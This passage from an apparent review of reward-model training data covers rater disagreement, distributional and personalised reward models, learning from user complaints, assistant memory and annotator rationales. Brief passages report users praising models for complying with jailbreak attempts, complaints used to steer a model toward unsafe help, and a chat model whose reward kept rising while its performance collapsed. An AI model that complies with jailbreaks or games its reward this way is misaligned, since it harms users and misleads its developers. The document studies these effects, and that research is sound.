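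This may partly explain why the less consistent raters were also more permissive (r = −0.65). Inconsistency was hardly related to age, sex, race or politics, so removing these raters would probably not remove one demographic group. It could still remove the values of a minority who think many borderline requests are acceptable. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether such filtering improves a reward model.

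Even a real change of mind is weak evidence that someone has no view. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared answers to their own past questions, then repeated the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. Leaving ties aside, a person who picks their preferred answer 80% of the time will pick the same answer twice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). In the Boltzmann model, that person has a preference of about 1.4 points and sometimes misjudges it. A person with no preference would pick the same answer twice 50% of the time.

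Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested whether common filters catch careless raters. They used two datasets in which earlier quality checks had identified the spammers, who made up 15% of raters in one and 19% in the other. The filters often removed honest people who disagreed with the majority. Most spammers were statistically indistinguishable from everyone else, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer every time. A rater who always clicks "safe" will agree with the majority on many items and pass any test that repeats a question. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of raters on the basis of their labels.

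Other evidence can help identify carelessness. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) treated high inconsistency as one possible sign of low effort, alongside failed attention checks, very short times and a lack of comments. The researchers then inspected the flagged raters' work by hand. Repeating questions is also fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 rating task would add $250.

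### What one score does with two groups

Raters may still disagree after the company has removed the careless ratings and clarified the question. A standard reward model has to combine their views into a single score for each answer.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20% gain 10. The average effect is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2, so mentioning it does more good than harm. But if everyone chooses the answer that benefits them, 80% of comparisons favor leaving the grant out, and Bradley-Terry gives mentioning it a score ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.4 lower than the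 alternative. The result would be the same if the poorer students gained 1,000 points, because a comparison records which answer someone preferred, not how much it mattered.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything, such as the students' income, that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model. They prove that when hidden context is present and raters compare all pairs equally often, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it would beat a randomly chosen alternative.

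Suppose 60% of raters rank a full answer first, an answer with a warning second, and a refusal last. The other 40% rank the answer with a warning first, then the refusal, then the full answer.

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 60% against the warning, 60% against the refusal | 60% |
| Answer with a warning | 40% against the full answer, 100% against the refusal | 70% |
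| Refusal | 40% against the full answer, 0% against the warning | 20% |

The reward model ranks the warning first, although most raters prefer the full answer. That may be a reasonable compromise, but the ranking depends on which answers the company happened to include in the data. Without refusals, the full answer would come first.

Raters can also exploit the rule. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer refusals to warnings, the warning's count would fall to 40% and the full answer would win. Their rejection of the warning would then be strategic, and the developer would be wrong to treat it as their judgement of the warning.

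Averaging does less damage when disagreement affects all answers alike. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the ranking generally matches average benefit if people's scores vary around each answer's average in the same way. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average benefit can be lost when raters disagree. They assume that each person's benefit from an answer lies between 0 and 1 and that each person makes one comparison. If β, which measures how reliably people choose the answer that benefits them more, is 5, no training method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best possible average benefit. When β is large, the worst case for standard RLHF is at least about twice as bad as the worst case for the best method, and it can worsen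 exponentially with β when training also keeps the model close to its starting behaviour. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, defend RLHF as a "decent" way to maximise average benefit if developers limit extreme rewards, but a policy with a good average can still serve a minority badly.

### Scores that show disagreement

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues replace the single score with a range of scores. In one version, each answer has a mean μ and a spread σ, and

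P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An answer with a large σ is one that people are likely to score very differently.

They tested the idea on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, without telling the model which criterion each rater had used. The answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined, so the method had detected the conflict.

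The researchers then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. Another version of their method, which used the bottom of each answer's range as its score, did so 13.4% of the time. It was 66.2% accurate on helpfulness, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

A range shows that people disagree, but not why. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the reasons in two large sets of preference pairs, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Raters had clearly conflicting preferences in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the disagreements into ten causes, which can overlap.

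| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
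| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Most of these disagreements come from what people want or how they read the request, though one rater may also notice a false statement that another misses. Ordinary reward models score answers in much the same way whether raters agree or conflict. A model that Zhang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings scored the preferred answer 1.57 points higher when raters agreed, and 1.34 points higher when some strongly preferred one answer and some the other. Their best distributional model would identify the divided pair about 65% of the time when given one divided pair and one agreed pair, compared with slightly less than half the time for ordinary models.

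Later work has shown that, in the version with a mean and a spread, raters' choices alone cannot set the scale of the scores. A gap of 1 between two answers' means with a combined spread of 1 produces the same 84% preference as a gap of 2 with a combined spread of 2. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds coarse labels of each answer's quality to set the scale. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) points out that distributional methods mainly detect hidden context and do not adapt a system to a new user.

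### A score for each person, or one rule for all

A company can learn a separate reward model for each person or group instead of combining their views. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) reduces the number of ratings this takes by learning a few reward functions that everyone shares and a set of weights for each rater. Suppose the shared functions are caution and detail. An answer with a warning scores 1 for caution and 0 for detail, and a full answer scores −1 and 2. A rater who weights caution at 0.8 and detail at 0.2 gives the warning 0.8 and the full answer −0.4. A rater with the reverse weights gives them 0.2 and 1.4. The company needs only enough ratings from each person to estimate these two weights.

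Li and colleagues found that personalised models predicted people's harm ratings significantly better than shared ones. Developers need to learn from a person's own ratings rather than from their demographic and psychological traits, which explained only 2.3% of the variance in harm ratings. Features of the requests explained 27.3%.

Some apparent differences in values are differences in how people use a scale. *PEBS* (2026) starts from the observation that raters use a 0–100 scale differently, so a model of the average rater may not match any of them. If one rater's 45 means the same as another's 55, a cut-off at 50 will make them appear to disagree when they agree.

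*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested leading reward models and found that they still struggle to predict what individuals want. More information about the user does not necessarily help. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people preferred answers that used their stored personal details in 38.7% of comparisons and answers that didn't in 41.9%. When the researchers told the chatbot to use those details wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. A reward model trained on these choices predicted people's strong preferences 72.8% of the time. People repeated their own strong preferences 74% of the time, so there may be little room for improvement on this kind of data.

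Averaging the outputs of separate models also defeats the purpose of keeping them separate. Muhumuza and colleagues trained a model with a separate output for each of 106 raters, then averaged the outputs to label new posts. On disputed posts, the averaged labels were right 54.5% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a model trained on majority labels.

The case for a single standard is strongest when an answer affects people other than the user. For example, a chatbot should not help with reactor sabotage just because its user is unconcerned about it. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) argues that some decisions, such as a shared safety policy, cannot preserve every disagreement indefinitely. It then matters whether the people affected have a say in what raters measure, how the company combines the raters' answers and when a rule becomes binding. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic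 Repair* (2026) objects that a personalised chatbot can hide a real conflict of values by agreeing with whoever is using it.

A majority vote also produces a single standard, but nobody has to defend it, and it changes with the mix of raters. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding minority groups' rules to the majority's, so that the system treats an answer as unsafe if any group's rules flag it. This protects groups whose concerns the majority overlooks, but it counts only objections. If five groups each wrongly flagged a different 5% of harmless answers, the system would treat a quarter of harmless answers as unsafe, and raters who found those answers acceptable could not overrule the flags.

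The two approaches suit different disagreements. Length, format and taste mostly affect the person who asked, so a rejection on those grounds should update what the system has learned about that user's preferences. Harm to others needs a shared rule, and whoever writes it can use the ratings to see where people disagree. In the tea case, the company would decide whether its chatbot may suggest home remedies, and then publish its decision. Raters would judge whether a reply follows that rule, and a rater who disagrees with the rule could say so separately instead of marking down the reply.

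## Complaints in chat logs

Unlike paid raters, ordinary chatbot users often reject an answer in their next message, for example by typing "No, I said Tuesday, not Thursday". Companies already have this feedback in their logs, but it is mixed in with everything else users type, and researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from it.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports mixed results from training models on user feedback. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) argues that this feedback is very useful and that the usual evaluations hide this. Both teams sort complaints into four kinds, which the second team proposed in 2024. The examples below come from the instructions they gave to AI classifiers.

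| Kind | Example | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "By house, I mean apartments, not condo" | The system misunderstood the request | Whether the request was clear |
| Pointing out an error with a correction | "No, I said Tuesday, not Thursday" | What the answer should have been | Whether the system could have known |
| Pointing out an error without a correction | "That is incorrect" | The user thinks something is wrong | Which part, and whether the user is right |
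| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure?" | The user has doubts | Whether the answer has a fault at all |

These kinds describe the form of a message rather than its cause. If the user did write "Tuesday" earlier, the correction points to a model error. If a user writes "No, the meeting is in Lisbon" and had never mentioned a city, the form is the same but the cause is missing context. Checking whether a correction repeats something from earlier in the conversation can often distinguish these causes. A bare "That is incorrect" gives no such clue, and the user may be mistaken.

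The two teams also define the fourth kind differently. Liu and colleagues mean a user who asks for clarification to get information that the answer left out, so the answer was probably incomplete. Don-Yehiya and colleagues mean a user who expresses doubt or asks the assistant to check, which can happen after a perfect answer.

Human constraints have no category of their own. A user who writes "I only have forty minutes" would probably count as correcting an error.

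### Finding the complaints

Liu and colleagues studied two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. WildChat users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their chats, and mostly wanted help with everyday tasks. LMSYS users came to Chatbot Arena to evaluate models, so some of their complaints may have been tests of how a model would react.

The researchers took 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat, and labelled every user message after the first. Earlier labels had covered only selected messages. Feedback was very common in long conversations. In the WildChat sample, 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards contained feedback, and praise was rare.

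*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from a larger count, which used GPT-4o to classify user messages in WildChat. Messages that retried a request and included feedback made up 26.5% of all messages and 83% of messages after the fifth turn. Only 1.25% were praise. Satisfied users have little reason to continue with the same request, so long conversations probably over-represent dissatisfied ones. The figures also leave out users who leave after a bad answer.

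Automatic detection worked poorly. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a prompt with worked examples and tested it on the fully labelled conversations. It found 36% of the feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback. It chose the right one of six labels (the four kinds of complaint, praise, or no feedback) 49% of the time, compared with 22% for an earlier prompt. Newer models should do better, but the labels are somewhat uncertain. When two of the researchers labelled the same conversations, their agreement on the exact kind of feedback was 0.60 out of 1.

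### Causes other than a poor answer

A refusal, a badly written request or a hostile user could also lead to a complaint. Liu and colleagues checked these explanations by comparing requests that led to complaints, requests that led to praise and random requests, with 1,000 of each from both collections.

Refusals made up less than 3% of the answers in every group, and the rate hardly differed between groups. The WildChat requests that drew complaints were no more toxic than usual, while those in LMSYS were slightly more toxic. On a rubric for request quality, the WildChat requests that drew complaints scored about the same as random ones (roughly 0.32 and 0.31), but those in LMSYS scored lower than random ones (0.23 against 0.31).

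The researchers concluded that most complaints result from unsatisfying answers. But any of the four causes can make an answer unsatisfying, and these checks do not show which one did. In LMSYS, the requests that drew complaints were also less specific, possibly because users had left out something the model needed.

The checks also showed that, in both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. When the researchers read some of them, they found that users tended to praise a model for complying with improper requests. Many of the praised requests in LMSYS were attempts to "jailbreak" the model, or trick it into doing something its developers had tried to prevent. A company that trained its model to repeat praised answers would be rewarding it for complying with such requests.

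### Training on what users wrote

For their main experiment, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini replace answers that users had complained about. It either answered the original request without seeing the old answer or the complaint, or wrote a new answer that took both into account. The researchers then trained two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations with one type of replacement or the other.

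GPT-4 scored the trained models on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written for the benchmark. WildBench has 1,024 real requests that are about five times as long, and the researchers used 500 of them. The table gives the scores for the models trained on WildChat.

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
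| Fresh answers | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers that used the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint improved results on MT-Bench but worsened them on WildBench, where fresh answers gave better results for both models. Fresh answers to randomly chosen requests did better still on WildBench, at 28.7 and 56.2, so knowing which requests had gone wrong didn't help there either. Training on LMSYS gave a similar pattern, except that using the complaint did not improve Mistral's MT-Bench score.

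Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are detailed and clear, and that a model trained to guess unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. One of their examples shows how this could happen. A user gets a plot and then asks, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" The new answer has labels, but the training data pairs it with the original request, which didn't mention them. The model therefore learns to add things people didn't ask for. Most people would be happy to get axis labels, but not many of the other additions a model could learn to make this way.

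The team also used a reward model to compare the two types of replacement directly. On LMSYS, the answers that used the complaint won 48% of comparisons when the reward model was given the complaint, and 19% when it was given just the original request. On WildChat, the figures were 44% and 9%. Some of the gap is expected, since an answer that meets a new request in the complaint can score lower when the complaint is left out.

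### Answers with a planted fault

Don-Yehiya and colleagues wanted cases in which they knew exactly what was wrong. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 model to 500 difficult questions and had Gemini 3 Flash write four versions of each answer, each with a different fault. One version reversed a cause and its effect, another left out an essential detail, a third replaced a name or number, and the last inverted a logical condition. For example, a database command to delete inactive users became a command to delete all users. Gemini also wrote a short complaint about each fault, in the style of a user typing quickly.

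A model then revised each faulty answer, with or without seeing the complaint. The researchers told a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, how to correct the fault, and it checked whether the revision had done so. They repeated the test on 1,000 real complaints, where a revision passed if it did what the user had asked.

| Test | Model that revised | Fixed with the complaint | Fixed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
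| Planted faults | Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 86.3% |
| Planted faults | Qwen3-8B, a small model | 77.9% | 42.7% |
| Real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 70% |
| Real conversations | Qwen3-8B | 53% | 26% |

The paper's text gives these figures for Qwen3-8B on planted faults, but its tables give 80.8% and 49.2%. The complaint makes a large difference in both sets of figures.

A complaint can be useful without including a correction, provided that the user is right. According to the tables, Qwen3-8B fixed 81% of planted faults when the user gave the correction, 66% when the user only named the problem, and about 60% when the user only said the answer was wrong. The users in this test were always right, because the model that planted each fault also wrote the complaint.

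### The judge that prefers the wrong answer

The researchers then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose the better of the two revisions without showing it the complaint. On real conversations, it preferred Gemini 3 Flash's revision made without the complaint in 55% of cases and the one made with it in 33%. Both revisions may have fixed the problem, so this preference is not necessarily a mistake. The researchers therefore looked at cases where only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem. With planted faults, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the fixed answer 54.6% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash's revisions and 80.8% for Qwen3-8B's. On real conversations, it did so only 34% and 54% of the time, respectively.

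Don-Yehiya and colleagues offer two explanations. A model that revises without a complaint makes more changes to style, and the judge seems to favor polish. Judges also do worse on faults they could not have fixed themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's revisions, it chose the fixed answer 88% of the time for faults it could fix without the complaint, and 72% of the time for faults it needed the complaint to fix.

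But these judges can detect the faults. When the judge compared o3's original answers with faulty versions that differed in almost nothing else, it chose the original at least 96.6% of the time for every type of fault. The judge apparently overlooks a fault when the two answers also differ in wording, length and layout.

The results on real conversations are less certain because the AI did not reliably judge whether a revision had fixed the problem. Its agreement with human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.81 for planted faults but only 0.24 for real complaints. For example, if the AI and the annotators each judged that 70% of revisions had fixed the problem, they would agree on 58% of cases by chance, 68% with a kappa of 0.24, and 92% with a kappa of 0.81.

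The 34% figure depends on these verdicts because they determine which answer counts as fixed, so some of the judge's apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the verdicts. The researchers also acknowledge that an answer can do what a real complaint asks without being better. If a cook objects to boiling the beans, a recipe that drops the boiling would satisfy the complaint but might not be a better recipe.

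### What remains of the disagreement

Both teams found that automated judges often prefer answers written without the complaint. Liu and colleagues took this as evidence that complaints are a noisy signal, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues took it as evidence that the judges are biased. The planted faults show that an accurate complaint helps a model repair the answer it is about. They don't show that training on complaints improves a model's answers to other people, which Liu and colleagues tested. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their finding to apply to training, but they did not train a model.

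Biased judging could explain part of the WildBench result, since GPT-4 did the scoring. But GPT-4 also scored MT-Bench, where using complaints mostly helped. The bias might be stronger on WildBench because its questions are harder, although neither paper tests this. The teams also used different complaints. Don-Yehiya and colleagues discarded more than half of theirs because they concerned only one user, while Liu and colleagues kept such complaints. Training on one user's wishes as if everyone shared them could lower a model's score even with a perfect judge.

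Other training experiments have had better results. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) had a model reassess its answer word by word in light of the user's next message. If a user asks for YES or NO, gets "YES, water is wet" and complains, training makes the extra words less likely and keeps the "YES". If the user's next message is about an unrelated subject, training changes almost nothing.

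The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations from a collection that other researchers had filtered for signs of feedback. Its score rose from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. A program scores the answers, so the gain cannot come from a judge's preference for polished writing. The result also suggests that a model can learn from complaints without following instructions less closely. When the researchers used 14,000 random conversations instead, the gain on IFEval was about half as large, and the score on hard maths and coding questions fell from 14.0 to 13.4. The choice of conversations therefore matters, though the effects are small.

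Jin and colleagues also found filtering essential. They trained on pairs of an original answer and a rewrite guided by the user's complaint, and discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original. If Don-Yehiya and colleagues are right about judges, such a filter could remove some of the most valuable corrections, because an automated judge is most likely to miss those.

Neither approach guarantees that a complaint should be acted on. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method cannot distinguish a well-meant message from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. A user who objects to a refusal may be pointing out a mistake or trying to get help with something harmful.

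### Vegan pasta for everyone

To find complaints that should change a model for all users, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to classify whether acting on each one would improve the answer for someone else with the same question. The output was yes for 47.9% of them. A human annotator reviewed 165 of these decisions and found 86% correct and 7% incorrect, and could not assess the rest.

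In one of the excluded cases, a user asked for a pasta recipe and later said that it should be vegan. The second message is worded like a correction, but the recipe had no error. Training on that message as general feedback would overgeneralise one user's request and push the model towards vegan pasta for everyone.

Discarding the message would avoid that mistake but lose information that could help this user. The user may be vegan and want only vegan recipes from now on, or they may be cooking for a vegan guest and want meat again tomorrow. The message is consistent with both, so the assistant would have to ask or wait for more evidence.

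Complaints about style have the same problem. Jin and colleagues summarised the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users and found that 36% wanted concise answers, while 50% wanted long and informative ones. A company that shortened every answer because the first group complained would disappoint the larger second group.

An early attempt to limit the effect of feedback came from Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*. They considered instructions such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss", which should not affect other emails. Their method, C3PO, turned one such sentence into training data in three steps:

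1. GPT-4 wrote requests to which the feedback applied, and others that looked similar but to which it did not. For feedback about answering Python coding questions with code alone, a similar-looking request was one for good C++ libraries. The researchers added unrelated requests from an existing dataset.
2. The model answered all of them as usual. It then revised its answers to the first group to follow the feedback.
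3. Training taught the model to prefer the revised answers in the first group and to keep giving its usual answers to the rest.

The quantity that training minimised had a term for each group:

loss = preference loss (feedback applies) + λ1·copying loss (unrelated) + λ2·copying loss (similar-looking)

The copying losses grow when the model's usual answers become less likely, and λ1 and λ2 set how much that counts.

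The researchers tested 100 pieces of feedback on a 7-billion-parameter model. The first score in the table, which has a maximum of 1, measures how much better the model followed the feedback than before. The second, ideally 0, measures how much its behaviour changed on requests that the feedback was not about.

| Method | Where the feedback applies | Where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Put the feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
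| Also ask the model to reason about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Preference training on the first group only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Models trained with C3PO overgeneralised far less but followed the feedback somewhat less closely. However, the researchers chose feedback that applied only in some contexts and usually named the context. Someone in a chat is more likely to write just "too many emojis", and GPT-4 would then have had to guess whether this applied to emails to the boss, all emails or everything.

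### Corrections in an assistant's memory

Many assistants now store what users tell them in a memory and consult it later, without retraining the model. A correction stored this way affects only the user who made it, but the assistant still has to decide how long the correction lasts and when it applies.

Before saving anything, some systems check whether a user's statement applies beyond the current task. *Jarvis* (2026) describes a voice assistant that saves "I usually spend forty dollars" as a lasting fact but treats "Only sixty tonight" as part of the current task. *MindMemOS* (2026) sorts corrections into those for the current task, those for a particular kind of situation and those that last. It discards the first kind and saves the second with the conditions for applying it. Without such conditions, an assistant may apply a rule to the wrong case, and *Decision Context* (2026) warns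 that this can leave it worse off than an assistant with no memory. The paper gives the example of a correction that holds only "for enterprise clients".

Existing assistants often lose these conditions. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined the memories of two personal agents, OpenJarvis and Hermes. OpenJarvis kept the limits on only 4–11% of the stored proposals that had them. After the user revised a value, Hermes still held the outdated one in 27–47% of cases.

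Even when the right preference is in memory, an assistant may not follow it. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 19 coding tasks built from one programmer's past corrections, such as a request to clean up temporary files. Agents with an ordinary memory system followed the relevant preferences in 42.5% of checks, compared with 31.6% for agents that had no record of them. Putting all the preferences in the prompt raised the rate to 55.0%. Using rules that specified when each preference applied, and checking the agent's work, raised it to 70.1%. The full TellOnce system writes such rules from users' corrections and leaves a rule inactive if its meaning or scope is unclear. Zhou and colleagues tested that process mainly with simulated users and acknowledge that ambiguous corrections remain hard to interpret.

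Assistants also apply preferences where they don't fit. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models on 1,227 pairs of situations. The user's preference and request were the same in both situations, but the preference should have guided only one of the answers. In one pair, the user drinks only hand-poured coffee and asks what to order at a market counter. When the user had plenty of credit, Claude Opus 5 recommended hand-poured coffee. When the user could afford only the self-serve urn, it told them to skip the urn and get coffee at another shop later.

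The models used the preference in both situations in 71–92% of the pairs, and handled both correctly in only 4–18%. They did much better when choosing from four prepared replies, and seven of the eight models got more than half of the pairs right. When GPT-6 Astra wrote its own answers, a stricter prompt raised its success rate from 18% to 27%. The researchers left out answers that offered one option for each possibility, although a user might well find them helpful.

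Filtering memories by topic does not solve this, because the coffee preference is relevant to both questions. Lu and colleagues found that a relevance filter let the preference through in both situations for 98.6% of pairs. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that assistants also retrieve memories unrelated to the request and then rely on them too heavily.

A user who notices that an assistant has learned the wrong thing may try to retract it in conversation. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studied agents that had saved users' claims in their notes, and found that this kind of retraction worked less well than telling the agent to edit the notes. Two messages asking for edits reduced later failures from 35.3% to 29.9% in one agent and from 36.5% to 30.9% in another, but about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes afterwards.

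## Annotators who explain choices they did not make

Chat users volunteer their complaints, but the cause of many is unclear. A company that pays annotators can ask them why they preferred one answer to another. They reply with a rationale, which is a person's stated reason for a judgement, whether or not that reason led to it.

### What a reason adds to a choice

Suppose an annotator compares two answers about a museum's opening hours. Answer A is short, blunt and correct, while answer B is long, friendly and wrong. The annotator picks A. They may have cared about accuracy, length or tone, and if all three reasons were equally likely before the choice, they are still equally likely after it. A thousand more choices between answers like these would not show which reason was the real one, because the three features always differ together.

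Now suppose the annotator writes, "B has the wrong time." That settles the matter if people give this reason only when accuracy decided their choice. But a factual mistake sounds like a better reason than a dislike of chatty answers, so people may cite it anyway, just as clinicians may record a postponement when the real obstacle is that they don't know the drug. If people who chose on accuracy always cite it, and people who chose on length or tone cite it a share q of the time, then

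P(accuracy decided the choice, given that the annotator cites it) = 1 / (1 + 2q)

The result is 83% if q is 10%, and 50% if q is 50%. If everyone cites accuracy, the result is back to one third, so the reason has added no information.

### Learning from reasons

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, collected reasons in two ways. Their users compared mushrooms with six features, such as colour, shape and smell. After choosing a mushroom, a user also said which of the two colours they preferred, which of the two shapes, and so on. The reward model learned from both kinds of answer:

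loss = (1 − w)·(loss on whole mushrooms) + w·(loss on single features)

A value of 0.5 for w worked best. Users also described which features had mattered, and the system treated any feature they left out as irrelevant to that choice. If someone preferred a mushroom for its colour and shape, the system assumed they would still prefer it if the two mushrooms swapped weights. With four unmentioned features, there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible swaps, so one answer becomes 16 training pairs.

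With simulated users, this method needed fewer comparisons than ordinary preference learning to learn an accurate reward model, especially when only a few features mattered. It also did better in a flight-booking task, where GPT-4 converted people's written descriptions into lists of relevant features.

A study with 36 people gave similar results. Those who answered all the questions and described their reasons did not take significantly longer than those who only chose. Oddly, people who answered the feature questions without describing anything did take longer, but the groups of 12 were too small to support firm conclusions about effort. The researchers also gave participants a scoring rule to work from, so participants already knew the reasons for their choices. The study therefore shows that people can report a reason they know, but it doesn't show that they usually know it.

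Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, added written reasons to ordinary preference pairs. They trained a language model to favour the preferred answer and also to produce the explanation:

loss = usual preference loss − γ·log P(rationale, given the request and which answer won)

Here γ sets how much the explanation counts. The method needed as little as a third of the data that ordinary training did. With the same amount of data, it raised the model's win rate against its starting version by 8–9%.

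However, a language model wrote these rationales after being told which answer had won, so they are guesses about someone else's choice. The guesses still affect what the trained model learns. When they mentioned conciseness, its answers became much shorter. If a language model guessed that the annotator chose the museum answer because it was short, training would favour short answers even if the annotator had cared only about the opening time.

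### Reward models that choose correctly for the wrong reason

Some newer reward models write out their reasons before they choose, so researchers can compare those reasons with people's. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, used GPT-5 to split expert annotators' written explanations into separate points. They asked 19 models to choose an answer and list five reasons, and measured the share of the experts' points that each model recovered.

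In one case, a user asked for advertisements of up to 100 characters for something called Tips. The expert preferred the second answer and made four points, including that the first answer left out the name and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also chose the second answer. o3 recovered three of the expert's points, while o3-mini recovered none and instead praised the emoji and the heading "Under 100 Characters" without checking the length. Across all the examples, even the best models recovered only about 40% of the experts' points.

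Training on labels alone made the reasons worse. One model's share of recovered points fell from 25% to 21%, and the proportion of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Wang and colleagues then rewarded the model for its reasons only when it also chose correctly. The share of recovered points rose to 37%, and one-sided praise almost disappeared. On creative writing judged by other annotators, though, the share rose only from 24% before training to 25%.

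Reward models trained this way scored 4 to 6 points higher on average across two benchmarks than those trained on labels alone. A chat model trained with one of them scored 69% on creative writing, compared with 62% for one trained with the label-only reward model. Rewarding reasons regardless of the choice failed because the model's choices stopped matching its reasons.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the quality of a reward model's reasons can predict how later training turns out. On one benchmark, two reward models picked the preferred answer almost equally often, at 74.7% and 74.1%. When they picked correctly, the first gave the wrong reasons 59% of the time and the second 40%. The researchers used each to train the same chat model. The chat model's performance collapsed with the first, even as its reward kept rising, and kept improving with the second. Across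 a handful of reward models, the chat model's later performance had a correlation of 0.95 with the share of choices that were right for the right reason, and 0.37 with accuracy alone.

However, the standard for a "right reason" came largely from a model. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations, working backwards from the winning answer in two of the three benchmarks, and then judged whether other explanations matched them. It had the lowest rate of wrong reasons of any model, at 1.6–5.6%, which is unsurprising because it was marked against its own explanations.

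These gains don't depend on whether the stated reasons caused anyone's choice. If an expert correctly points out that an advertisement is too long, a reward model that learns to count characters will judge better, even if the expert actually chose the other advertisement for its friendlier wording. A real fault is enough for correcting a model's errors, but learning what a particular person wants also requires that the stated reason caused their choice.

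### Fifty annotators and 200 swapped answers

Psychologists have long doubted that people know why they make their choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, cites a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and people described nonexistent differences between the pairs.

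In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found an effect they called choice blindness. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes their experiment. People chose which of two faces they found more attractive, then explained their choice while holding the photograph. In three of 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. People missed 87% of the swaps at the time. Some then cited features only the rejected face had, while others described the face they had actually chosen.

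Forgetting does not seem to be the whole explanation. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, altered people's ratings of faces by three points on a ten-point scale. People missed about 41% of the changes. But when the researchers later asked for the original ratings, people gave the altered number in only 3% of cases.

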